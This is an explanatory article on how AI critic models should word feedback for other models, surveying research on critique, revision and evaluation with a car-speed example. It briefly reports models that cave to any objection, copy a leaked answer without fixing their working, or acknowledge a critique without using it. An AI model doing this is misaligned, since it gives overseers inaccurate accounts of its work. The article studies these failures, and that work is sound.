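# How AI critics should phrase feedback so that other models can use it

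## What an AI critic does and who uses its feedback

An AI critic is a language model that comments on a piece of output, such as an essay, proof, program or research report. The output may come from another model or from the critic itself. A model, rather than a person, then uses the comments to rewrite the output, learn from its mistakes, or arrive at a score.

Interest in critics comes largely from tasks that have no answer key. Developers can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against a test, but they cannot check a short story or a long research report that way. A second model can still score the text, but Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that scores can rank two texts without explaining which quality is missing or which edit would help. A fluent but incomplete text can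 get the same score as one that is well sourced but badly organised. A critic can explain the difference in ordinary language, but whether the next model can use that feedback depends partly on how the critic words it.

### Roles and notation

The process starts with an instruction, x, and a first output, y0. The critic reads both and writes a critique, c, of that output. The receiver is the model that reads the critique and writes a revision, y1. This notation comes from Kim and colleagues. Papers also call the receiver an actor, solver, refiner or generator. The receiver is usually the model that wrote y0, but it can be a different one. When the critic and receiver are the same model, the feedback is self-critique.

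A school problem shows the notation at work. The instruction x is: a car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h; what is its average speed for the whole trip? The model's first output y0 is:

> The two speeds are 30 and 60. Their average is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45. The average speed is 45 km/h.

The right answer is 40 km/h. The outward journey takes two hours and the return takes one, so the car covers 120 km in 3 hours. The model took the plain average of the two speeds, which is correct only if the car spends equal time at each. This is the only error, and it is in the second sentence of the model's answer. The model read the question correctly and did the arithmetic correctly.

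### The parts of a critique

A critique can have up to five parts. The verdict is a judgement of whether the output is right, or whether it is good enough. The location is where the fault is, such as a line of code, a step in a calculation or a paragraph. The reason explains why that part is faulty. The importance is how much the fault matters compared with the others. The remedy is what the receiver should do about it. Few critiques have all five parts. Here are six critiques that a critic might write about the answer of 45 km/h.

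| Name | Text of the critique | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Wrong." | Verdict |
| Generic critique | "Check your reasoning." | None |
| Located critique | "The step (30 + 60) / 2 gives the two speeds equal weight, but the car spends two hours at 30 km/h and only one at 60 km/h." | Location, reason, implied verdict |
| Located critique with remedy | The same text, then: "Divide total distance by total time." | Location, reason, remedy, implied verdict |
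| Answer-revealing critique | "Wrong. The right answer is 40 km/h." | Verdict, with the result in place of a remedy |
| False alarm | "The answer leaves out the stop at the turning point. Add the waiting time to the journey." | Location, reason and remedy for a fault that is not there |

The bare verdict rules out 45 and leaves every other number open. The generic critique, "Check your reasoning," offers less, because it would fit a correct answer just as well. A receiver that takes it literally can't tell whether to change anything. A receiver may instead guess that the critic asked for a check because the answer is wrong, but that guess is unreliable.

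Researchers do study very short critiques of this kind. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models with both comments and numerical scores, examines three types of critique. The first is a single sentence saying that the solution is incorrect. The second adds the correct answer (7/25 in the printed example). In the third, which is longer, a model assesses the solution step by step and ends with a verdict. The first two don't need a critic, because a simple program with access to the answer key can fill them in.

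When a critique reveals the answer, the receiver can copy "40 km/h" into its last line without fixing the faulty averaging. Anyone who then checks only the final number will count the critique as a complete success. Suppose the car goes out at 40 km/h instead and still returns at 60. The trip now takes two and a half hours, and the right answer is 48. The faulty method gives 50, and the copied answer of 40 is also wrong. "Divide total distance by total time" gives 48, and the same method works for any other pair of speeds.

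The false alarm names a specific omission, explains it and proposes a repair, but the problem mentions no stop. Someone who judged the six texts by their wording, without going back to x, might well take it for a good critique and rank it above "Wrong." A receiver that follows the comment has to invent a waiting time. One that checks it against the instruction will discard it and have no useful feedback, because the critic also missed the real error. The critic would still pass a test that looked only at verdicts, because it correctly implies that 45 is wrong.

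None of the six involves importance, because a critic has nothing to rank when an answer has only one fault. Importance begins to matter with longer outputs. Kim and colleagues note that feedback can be easy to follow yet produce only superficial edits or address low-priority problems. If a critic lists nine misplaced commas in a report before a central claim that lacks evidence, its feedback is complete but doesn't show the receiver what to fix first.

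Judging an output and helping to repair it are also separate abilities, and researchers train critics for each one. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic to tell good outputs from bad ones, which the paper calls discriminability, and to give helpful feedback. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards its critic for correct verdicts and for the accuracy of the revisions that follow. According to *Critique-RL*, earlier experiments typically relied on an oracle, meaning an answer key or outside tool that determines whether the output is right, so the critic only had to write the advice. In the car problem, such a critic would be told at the start that 45 was wrong. A critic working on a new question has no oracle, so it may miss an error or flag a correct answer as wrong.

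### Revising at once

The most direct way to use a critique is to give it to the receiver and ask for a revision. The receiver reads the question x, its first answer y0 and the critique c, then writes a revised answer y1. Its weights don't change, so it will make the same mistake on the next question unless it gets another critique. A single model can write the answer, the critique and the revision, as in Self-Refine (2023). Reflexion (2023) keeps the written feedback in memory for later attempts, so the feedback helps for a little longer without any training.

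In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the Copilot agent that compiles research reports. OpenAI's GPT writes the response and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for accuracy and quality before the user sees it, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early-access customers* (Sophia, 2026). Microsoft expects to let Claude write and GPT review as well. In its announcement, *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* (2026), Microsoft claims that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than a competitor's product, Perplexity Deep Research, on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. That figure doesn't compare Researcher with and without the review, so it can't show how much the review contributed. It is also unclear whether GPT ever reads Claude's comments. Microsoft's help page describes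 a step that "checks and improves a draft report", which suggests that Claude makes the changes itself.

### Turning critiques into training material

A critique can also permanently change the model that receives it. A language model's output depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and judgements of quality are commonly used to adjust them in two ways.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is normally a scalar, meaning a single number, with no explanation of why the output received it. When there is no answer key, the number often comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict how good an output is, typically using people's choices between outputs.

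In preference training, the developer supplies a better and a worse response to the same instruction, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Critiques are a convenient source of such pairs because a successful revision (y1) is better than the original response (y0).

Kim and colleagues built their pairs this way, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as the receiver. It wrote a first output (y0), received a critique and wrote a revision (y1). A judge model that did not see the critique then compared the two versions, and only revisions it preferred could enter the training set. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rewards the model for moving towards y1 more than towards y0, relative to a frozen copy of itself from before the update. During this training, the receiver sees the instruction without the critique, and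 learns to make its first attempt closer to what it used to write after criticism.

Their results allow a rough comparison between using critiques for immediate revision and using them to make training data. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, Qwen3-8B's first outputs scored 72.33. Immediate revision raised the score to 73.82, using critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model with no special training as a critic. Training on 6,000 pairs made with the same critic raised it to 75.41, with the model now writing without critiques. The comparison is not quite fair, because the judge had removed unsuccessful revisions from the training pairs, while the score for immediate revision includes every revision. Still, a critic that helps only modestly with immediate revision can be more useful as a source of training data, provided that someone filters out the unsuccessful revisions.

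The filter has to check the working as well as the final answer. Suppose a critic writes "Wrong. The right answer is 40 km/h" and the receiver just pastes 40 under its old calculation. The resulting pair favours a response whose working does not support its conclusion, and a judge that checks only the number will let it through. Developers can also train on the text of the critique. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Luo and others, who found that models can learn from verbal feedback without it first being reduced to a scalar reward.

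### Writing a critique before giving a score

A grader is a model that scores outputs, and a reward model is a grader whose scores are used in training. Some graders write a critique before giving a score. The order matters because a language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. If a grader has already written that the averaging step ignores the time spent at each speed, that sentence helps determine the score. If the grader gives the score first, any explanation it adds afterwards can't change that score.

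The judge that Kim and colleagues used to reward their critics follows this order, though with numbers in place of prose. It reads the instruction, the first output, the critique and the revision together. It first gives separate scores for the soundness of the critique, how far the receiver followed it, improvement in the aspect the critique addressed, and faithfulness to the original instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the only score used in training. The other four structure the judgement and let the researchers see afterwards how a critique did on each count.

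When a critique is used to judge y0, the model that wrote y0 may never see it, so different parts of the critique become useful. The verdict, location and reason all affect the score, and so does the fault's importance, since a grader has to decide how many points to deduct. A remedy adds little, because 45 km/h is equally wrong whether or not the grader knows how to correct it. Sometimes the verdict is enough. *RefCritic* tests its critic as a filter for majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer is chosen. The critic's verdicts determine which answers are counted, and the paper reports that the advantage of filtering grew with the number of votes.

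## How researchers measure whether a critique helped

Researchers can score the critique itself or the revision that the receiving model makes in response. Scoring only the critique takes less work, but it doesn't measure how the receiving model uses it.

### Scoring the critique by itself

The simplest measure is a rating from a judge model that reads the instruction, the output and the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which has the judge compare two critiques on accuracy, clarity, constructiveness, objectivity, thoroughness and tone. The judge can rate several of these without checking the criticism against the problem, so the false alarm about the stop may score well. High ratings don't guarantee better revisions. Kim and colleagues found that larger critics consistently earned higher ratings, but on average their critiques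 helped the same receiver little more than those of smaller critics.

When a problem has an answer key, researchers can score a critique by whether it correctly calls the answer right or wrong, as the earlier benchmark CriticBench does. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 100 maths problems by asking graduate students whether each critique's analysis was sound. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of the critiques, but nearly a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) had a poor analysis, for example one that blamed the wrong step.

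Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, look inside the text. Their method, MetaCritique, splits a critique into its smallest self-contained statements. GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then decides which statements are true and which reference points the critique covers. Three scores follow:

- Precision = true points in the critique ÷ all points in the critique
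- Recall = reference points that the critique covers ÷ all reference points
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference critique of the answer 45 km/h has five points: the answer is wrong, the averaging step weights both speeds equally, the car spends two hours at 30 km/h, it spends one hour at 60 km/h, and the right method is total distance over total time. "Wrong." makes one true point, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.2 and its F1 0.33. The located critique with remedy makes four true points and implies the verdict, so it scores 1 on all three measures. If the critic then adds the false alarm about the stop, which contains two false points, precision drops to 4/6 and F1 to 0.8. That is still far above the score for "Wrong.", because MetaCritique counts points without weighing the damage each could do. Yet a receiver that followed every comment would add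 a waiting time and get the answer wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 flawed answers, each with one critique by a person and two by models. MetaCritique's F1 correlated with human scores at 0.84 for the human critiques and 0.89 for the model critiques, compared with 0.51 and 0.39 for a plain GPT-4 rating from 1 to 7. This comparison favours MetaCritique because the human scores used the same points, references and formula. It shows that GPT-4 labels the points much as people do, but not that F1 measures usefulness. In a follow-up that tested usefulness more directly, GPT-4 revised an answer using either the better-scoring or the worse-scoring of two critiques. Both human and GPT-4 judges more often preferred the revision based on the better-scoring critique.

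Recall also penalises brevity, so a critic who names only the fault that matters will lose marks. The human critiques made 3.3 points on average, against 7.0 in the references, and humans ranked first of five critics on precision but fourth on recall. Sun and colleagues accept that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where no single reference can list all the good advice.

### Comparing the revision with the first output

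Gain is the score of the revision minus the score of the first output, S(y1) − S(y0). With an answer key, S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without an answer key, S usually comes from a grader, so the gain is only as reliable as the grader.

A receiver's starting accuracy limits how much it can improve, so one that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 percentage points. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports normalized gain, which is the rise in accuracy divided by the share of problems initially unsolved. A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a normalized gain of 0.5.

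An average gain can conceal damage. The fix rate is the share of wrong first outputs that the revision makes right, and the break rate is the share of right first outputs that the revision makes wrong. If a is the accuracy of the first outputs, then:

gain = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong outputs and breaks 10% of right ones. If half the first outputs are right, revision fixes 15 in every 100 and breaks 5, so accuracy rises by 10 points. If 80% are right, it fixes 6 and breaks 8, so accuracy falls by 2 points. An experiment that sends only wrong outputs to the critic can't detect this loss, because it includes no right outputs that revision could break.

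Researchers can also use the two rates to spot a receiver that changes its answer whenever anyone objects, because both will be high. *ReCrit* (2026) labels each revision by whether the answer was correct before and after the feedback. It warns that training only on opposing comments can teach a model this habit, so its training mixes opposing, neutral and supportive comments.

Open-ended tasks need a less strict measure. *CriticGen* (2026) compares each revision with the original on one rubric item and counts it as improved, unchanged or degraded. Its trained model improved 73.2% of cases and degraded 6.7%, while Mistral-7B, the weakest model in the comparison, improved 56.7% and degraded 27.4%. Because each comparison covers only one item, a revision that improves a report's evidence but ruins its structure can still count as improved.

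Adherence, one of the scores that Kim and colleagues collect from a judge, measures whether the receiver did what the critique requested. A receiver can have high adherence and still give a worse answer, for example by adding a waiting time to the car journey because the critique asked for one. A receiver can also acknowledge a critique without using it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) made a maths solver begin its reply with a sentence acknowledging the reviewer's critique, and interprets the negative result as a sign that the solver could write the sentence without the critique affecting its solution.

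### Scoring critiques by the corrections they lead to

Tang and colleagues designed the RealCritic benchmark to score critiques by the corrections they lead to. A model receives a question and a solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. The model's score is the share of its corrected solutions that have the right final answer. The benchmark has 2,093 questions from eight datasets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions. It tests both self-critique, in which the model critiques and corrects its own solution, and cross-critique, in which it does the same for another model's solution.

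Self-critique lowered the average scores of five of the six models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, by 1.8 to 5.1 points. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, whose average rose from 59.3% to 62.6%. Its largest gain was on a college maths set, where it started at 20.1%, about half the score of the other models, and finished level with them. It may have recognised its own mistakes or recovered from something odd in its first attempts. A second attempt without a critique would help distinguish these explanations, but RealCritic compares the correction only with the first answer.

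In cross-critique, about half of the supplied solutions were right, so a model that changed nothing would score roughly 50%. The six models scored between 55.1% and 65.6%. On a separate set of only wrong solutions, where the score is the fix rate, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of school-level problems but only 18.7% of olympiad problems. Changing right answers to wrong ones did the most harm on two specialist sets, GPQA and MMLU-STEM, where it lowered scores by 15 to 30 points. If those points are shares of all answers, as the totals suggest, the break rate (the share of right answers made wrong) was roughly 30% to 60%.

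A score above 50% still doesn't prove that the critique helped. Four of the six models scored higher when they answered the questions from scratch than when they corrected someone else's solution. GPT-4o, for example, got 58.6% from scratch and 55.1% by correcting. A model could therefore beat the baseline by ignoring the given solution. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model to keep every step before the first error, and a human check of 100 critiques found that 98% complied with the format. But a model can follow the format even if its new steps come from a fresh solution rather than from the critique. And since the same model writes the critique and the correction, the score doesn't show whether a different model could use the critique.

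### Why a gain does not show that the critique caused it

A student model may improve simply because it gets another try. Cupiał and colleagues measured this effect with thirteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each student had up to ten attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker ended the exchange once an answer was right. The table gives the average gain in percentage points when the student received no feedback, its own feedback, or feedback from whichever teacher model worked best for it.

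| Task | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, students got more than half of the best teacher's gain with no feedback. The last column also overstates the gain to expect from a teacher chosen in advance, because it uses the best teacher for each student. The checker helps in all three conditions because it stops revision once an answer is right, and because students can infer from each new turn that their last answer was wrong.

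The critique may also have leaked the answer. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) scans each message and masks any span that reveals the solution. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gives the feedback writer the correct answer, tells it not to reveal that answer, and masks the answer in case it does. Masking can still leave in hints that make the answer easy to work out. If the answer is 40 km/h, "The car covers 120 km in 3 hours" doesn't state it but leaves the receiver only one division to do. Cupiał and colleagues had a judge model look for leaks of any kind in two of their tasks and found them in no more than 5% of teacher messages.

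Feedback that reveals the answer can distort conclusions about wording. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), a study of human learners, found that differences linked to two features of the feedback were statistically significant only when the data included messages that revealed the answer.

Each of the usual controls tests a different explanation for the gain.

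| Control | What the receiver gets | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | A request to revise | A second attempt is enough |
| Generic critique | A comment that fits almost any output | Any prompt to look again would work |
| Critique of another output | A real critique attached to the wrong text | The length, tone and format of a critique are enough |
| Masked answer | The real critique with the answer removed | The receiver copied the answer |

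The wording of a generic critique affects how tough a control it is. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." That text would fit any wrong solution, but it also tells the model that its solution is wrong, so it is a tougher control than a neutral request to check. The paper also runs the leak test in both directions, with one variant that removes only the answer and another that removes only the critique.

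A critique of another output works like a placebo in a drug trial, because it keeps the form of a critique but removes the relevant content. Kim and colleagues found that critiques matched to the right output beat mismatched critiques, generic critiques and no critique. By contrast, *Form, Not Content?* (2026) found that a placebo scored highest among the methods that altered the models' weights. It tested whether small code models could learn to repair their own errors, using an analysis fixed in advance and a placebo in which the errors no longer matched. It labeled methods "form" if they produced an effect but failed the test for content.

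### Revisions with and without feedback

*Constitutional AI* (2022) contains an early test of whether a written critique is needed. Anthropic researchers asked a model to criticise its own harmful response against a written principle and then rewrite it. For comparison, they also asked for a rewrite without a critique. A 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on people's judgements of harmlessness, scored both versions.

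Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The request to rewrite already told the model to remove harmful content, so even revisions written without a critique had something close to a generic one. For the large models, that instruction seems to account for most of the improvement. The researchers still kept the critiques, partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

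Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran a similar comparison with users' comments. For their synthetic data, they took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four ways: reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, and inverting a logical condition. Gemini also wrote short comments in the style of a user who had noticed the error. For their natural data, they took 1,000 pieces of real feedback from recorded conversations, keeping comments that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question.

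A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised the answers with and without the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

| Data | Receiver | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Natural | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Natural | Small | 26% | 53% |

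The synthetic results are the stronger evidence. The judge knew how to correct the planted error, so the percentages are fix rates. Its decisions also agreed well with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The small model's figures are different in the paper's text (42.7% and 77.9%), but the benefit is similar. Every first answer was faulty, so the experiment has no break rate.

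The synthetic feedback in the table also tells the receiver how to fix the error, sometimes by supplying the missing word or number. On a smaller sample, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested comments that only named the problem. The small model resolved 65.9% of cases with these comments and 59.5% with comments such as "Wrong." About half of the small model's benefit therefore remained when the comments left out the fix. The large model resolved 92.8% of cases with comments that named the problem and 89.7% with comments such as "Wrong."

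The natural results are harder to interpret. The judge had only the user's comment to go by, so it measured how well each revision followed that comment, even though one of the two was written without access to it. The judge also agreed poorly with the human check, with a kappa of 0.24.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked the judge to choose the better of the two revisions, a common way to measure improvement on open-ended tasks. On the synthetic data, it preferred the large model's revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. In 205 cases, only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, yet the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. For the small model, whose errors were easier for the judge to spot, the figure was about 81%. Feedback led to more substantive changes, while revisions without it contained more stylistic changes,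 which the judge seemed to favor. A judge with that preference can choose the revision without feedback even when the critique led to a real fix.

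## Saying what is wrong, where and why

People who ask for specific feedback may want the critic to locate the fault, name its kind, or explain why it is a fault. Each spares the receiver a different part of the work, as the car problem shows. The model answered 45 km/h because it took the plain average of 30 and 60, but the right answer is 40.

| Comment | What the receiver can stop checking | What it still has to find |
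|---|---|---|
| Verdict only: "Wrong." | Nothing, though it can rule out 45 | The faulty step, what is wrong with it, and what should replace it |
| Location: "The fault is in (30 + 60) / 2 = 45." | Its reading of the two speeds | Whether the sum or the method is wrong |
| Kind: "The method is wrong, but the arithmetic is fine." | The arithmetic | Where the method fails and which one fits |
| Reason: "A plain average counts both speeds equally, but the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h." | The speeds and the arithmetic | How to give each speed its proper weight |

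A label such as "wrong method" is enough in an answer of three sentences. In a proof of forty steps, the receiver would have to go through all of them looking for a match. The reason is worth more because it comes close to being a remedy. Once the receiver knows that the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h, it only has to count that speed twice: (30 + 30 + 60) / 3 = 40. (The comment "45 is too high" would be directional feedback, which concerns the remedy more than the fault.)

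A comment can also locate an error correctly but give the wrong reason for it. "The step (30 + 60) / 2 is wrong because 30 + 60 is 100" points to the faulty step, but a model that relies on this reason will answer 50.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the *Critique-GRPO* paper, estimates how much searching a critique can save by locating the error. In its model, a solution has L steps, and each step has |S| options, only one of them right. A receiver that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to try nearly all |S|^L combinations. If a critic marks the first wrong step after every attempt, the receiver can keep the steps before it and change only that one, so it needs about |S| × L attempts at most. If the critic also supplies the right step, about L attempts are enough.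 For a solution of five steps with four options each, the three totals are 1,024, 20 and 5.

The calculation assumes that the critic never marks the wrong step and that the receiver leaves the earlier steps alone. Real problems also have more than one good solution. But it gives a reason to expect that saying where the error is matters more as outputs get longer.

### Specific and generic comments compared

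*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of whether specific comments work better than vague ones. Each model criticised and revised its own output for up to four rounds. In the first condition, the prompt called for feedback that was specific (it identified phrases to change) and actionable (it contained an action likely to improve the output). For a slow program, such a comment might be "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop". The second condition used generic comments, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and in the third the model kept revising without any feedback.

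| Task | Specific, actionable feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The scores for programs are the percentage that the model sped up. For the other two tasks, they are the percentage of outputs that evaluators preferred.

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, but its lead over generic feedback was large only for sentiment reversal, at 12 points. The lead was 1.5 points for programs and 2.4 for acronyms. On the two writing tasks, sentiment reversal and acronyms, generic feedback produced about 70% of the improvement that specific feedback produced over no feedback. A model told only to "improve this" can apparently find many of the improvements by itself, as the large model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment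 did after comments like "Wrong."

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the comment about the loop includes both where to look and what to do there. The results therefore can't show how much of the 12 points came from each.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) has a cleaner design, though it tests critiques for training and not for immediate revision. It built three training sets with the same wrong answers and corrections, and changed only the critiques. One set had critiques of the actual error, one had real critiques of unrelated problems, and one repeated a fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three trained models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%. We can learn little about critiques from this near-tie, because the model already scored 85.3% before training and had almost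 no room to improve.

A critic has to find an error before it can give specific feedback on it. In mathematics, Madaan and colleagues' method improved their models' scores by only 0 to 0.2 points, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

### Correcting an error once its place is known

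*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models find mistakes separately from how well they correct them. Google's PaLM 2 wrote step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, and the researchers marked the first mistaken step, if any, in each of 2,186 solutions. On the four tasks where people did the marking, they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases.

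To test correction, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. They cut the solution off just before the faulty step and had the model rewrite that step, drawing up to eight versions to get a different one, and then finish the solution. As a control, they did the same from a step chosen at random. The table gives the fix and break rates for both the true and the random locations.

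| Task | Average steps | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets (Dyck languages) | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

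Giving the model the true location of the mistake fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers as giving it a random location. The advantage was greatest for the bracket puzzles, which have by far the longest solutions, so a random location is seldom the right one. This fits the expectation that location is more useful in long outputs. But most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so "can correct them" in the title somewhat overstates the result.

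The break rates are rough because four of the tasks had only 45 right answers each, but they matter when the model receiving the feedback is usually right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled-objects task, the method would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The method can turn a right answer wrong because a solution sometimes reaches that answer despite a faulty step, and rewriting the step changes what follows.

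They also simulated critics that sometimes point to the wrong step. On most tasks, the fix rate exceeded the break rate only when the critic was right at least 60% to 70% of the time, roughly, and GPT-4's average accuracy was lower than that. A small model that they trained to find mistakes beat PaLM 2 without that training on four of the five tasks, but it was also well below that level. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models still had trouble finding the first error in a student's solution, even when given a correct solution. Neither paper covers the strongest models of 2026.

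The correction experiment isolates the effect of knowing where an error is, since the model gets no label, reason or remedy. But the model never reads a comment either, which limits what the experiment shows about phrasing critiques. Tyen and colleagues removed the wrong step and sampled until they had a new one, whereas a model that reads "step 4 is wrong" still has the old step 4 in view and may write it again. A written critique may therefore help less than their results suggest.

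When a system makes several model calls in a row, saying where an error is includes saying which call failed. *MoMHa* (2026) has a model repeatedly rewrite the program that strings such calls together, using the results of earlier versions as feedback. On a synthetic text-classification task, the best program reached 57.0% accuracy when the model was given a full record of every call, 41.0% when it was given only scores, and 34.9% when it was given scores and a summary in ordinary language. The paper's most likely explanation is that the summary hid which call had failed, so the model made broad rewrites when a small repair would have been enough. This is one ablation on one artificial task, but the summary resembles a fluent critique that doesn't say where the error is.

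### A separate critic for each kind of error

Naming the kind of error can help the critic as well as the receiver, because the critic can then look for only that kind. In *MAF* (Multi-Aspect Feedback), Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a separate critic for each kind of error, such as missing steps, redundant information or failures of common sense. Most of the critics were the same OpenAI model with different prompts, while a Python interpreter checked the syntax of programs. Nathani and colleagues report that a single prompt listing many kinds of error produced good feedback on the first few and much worse feedback on the rest.

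When ChatGPT received the feedback, the separate critics raised its accuracy from 72.0% to 77.8% on GSM-IC, a set of school maths problems padded with irrelevant facts. Self-Refine, with its single critic, reached 76.0%. On DROP, a test of reasoning about written passages, both methods lowered the score, the separate critics by 2.8 points and the single critic by 25.2. Some of that difference may come from the number of revisions rather than from dividing the feedback by kind of error. The figures for the separate critics come after two rounds of revision and those for Self-Refine after four, and according to the paper, further rounds can spoil a good answer.

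Removing one critic at a time gives a better idea of which kinds of critic mattered. ChatGPT solved 73 of 100 sampled GSM-IC problems without revision and 79 with all the critics.

| Critic removed | Problems right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Redundant information | 70 |
| Common sense | 73 |
| Missing steps | 79 |
| Variable names | 79 |

The redundancy critic contributed most, and GSM-IC problems contain irrelevant information meant to mislead the solver. A set of categories therefore works when it matches the faults the receiver makes, and someone has to know those faults in advance. Nathani and colleagues list as a limitation that a person must choose the critics for each new kind of task. The sample is also small, and the full system scored 78 in another comparison in the same paper, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful here.

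### Adding the reason to the location

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, tested what a fuller comment adds beyond the location of an error. They split the task of removing false claims from document summaries into three steps: detect, critique and refine. A small checking model compares each sentence of the summary with the document. For every sentence it flags, a critic quotes the faulty words, explains how they conflict with the document and suggests a fix. The receiver then gets all the comments together, with an instruction to edit as little as possible.

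The comparison used one critic trained to give only the location of an error and another trained to give the location, reason and suggested fix. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, made the revisions, and GPT-4 scored their factual consistency from 1 to 5.

| Critique | TofuEval: rise in score | TofuEval: summaries improved | UltraChat: rise in score | UltraChat: summaries improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
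| Location only | 0.19 | 13% | 0.04 | 8% |
| Location, reason and fix | 0.39 | 16% | 0.19 | 18% |

The fuller comments did better on both sets of summaries. But Wadhwa and colleagues added the reason and the fix together, so either could account for the difference.

*CriticGen* comes closer to separating them. Its model writes a score, a reason, a suggestion and then the rewritten answer. When the researchers left the reasons out of its training data, the share of answers it improved fell from 73.5% to 60.5%. Leaving out the suggestions lowered it to 61.6%, so reasons seem to matter about as much as suggestions. But the same model writes the critique and the rewrite, so training on reasons may just have made it better at rewriting. The experiment doesn't show whether a separate model would lose as much if it received critiques without reasons.

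Making detection a separate step helped small critics far more than large ones. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained Llama 3 to find and describe errors in one step, it learned to report "no error" almost every time and matched only 1% of the errors that human annotators had explained. When a separate model checked for errors first, it matched 58%. GPT-4 matched 76% unaided and 61% with the checker, presumably because the checker missed some faulty sentences that GPT-4 would have caught. The revised summaries were about equally good with or without the checker.

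The experiments also included critics that other researchers had trained to comment on overall quality. These critics focused on missing details, even when the prompt asked about factual errors. One of them, SelFee 7B, commented on the TofuEval summaries, and Llama 2, a weak receiver, revised the summaries using those comments. GPT-4 scored 41% of the revised summaries lower than the originals and 3% higher. Asking for more detail is reasonable for many texts, but when a summary is being checked for accuracy, each added detail is another chance to make a mistake.

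### A verdict, the right answer or a reasoned critique

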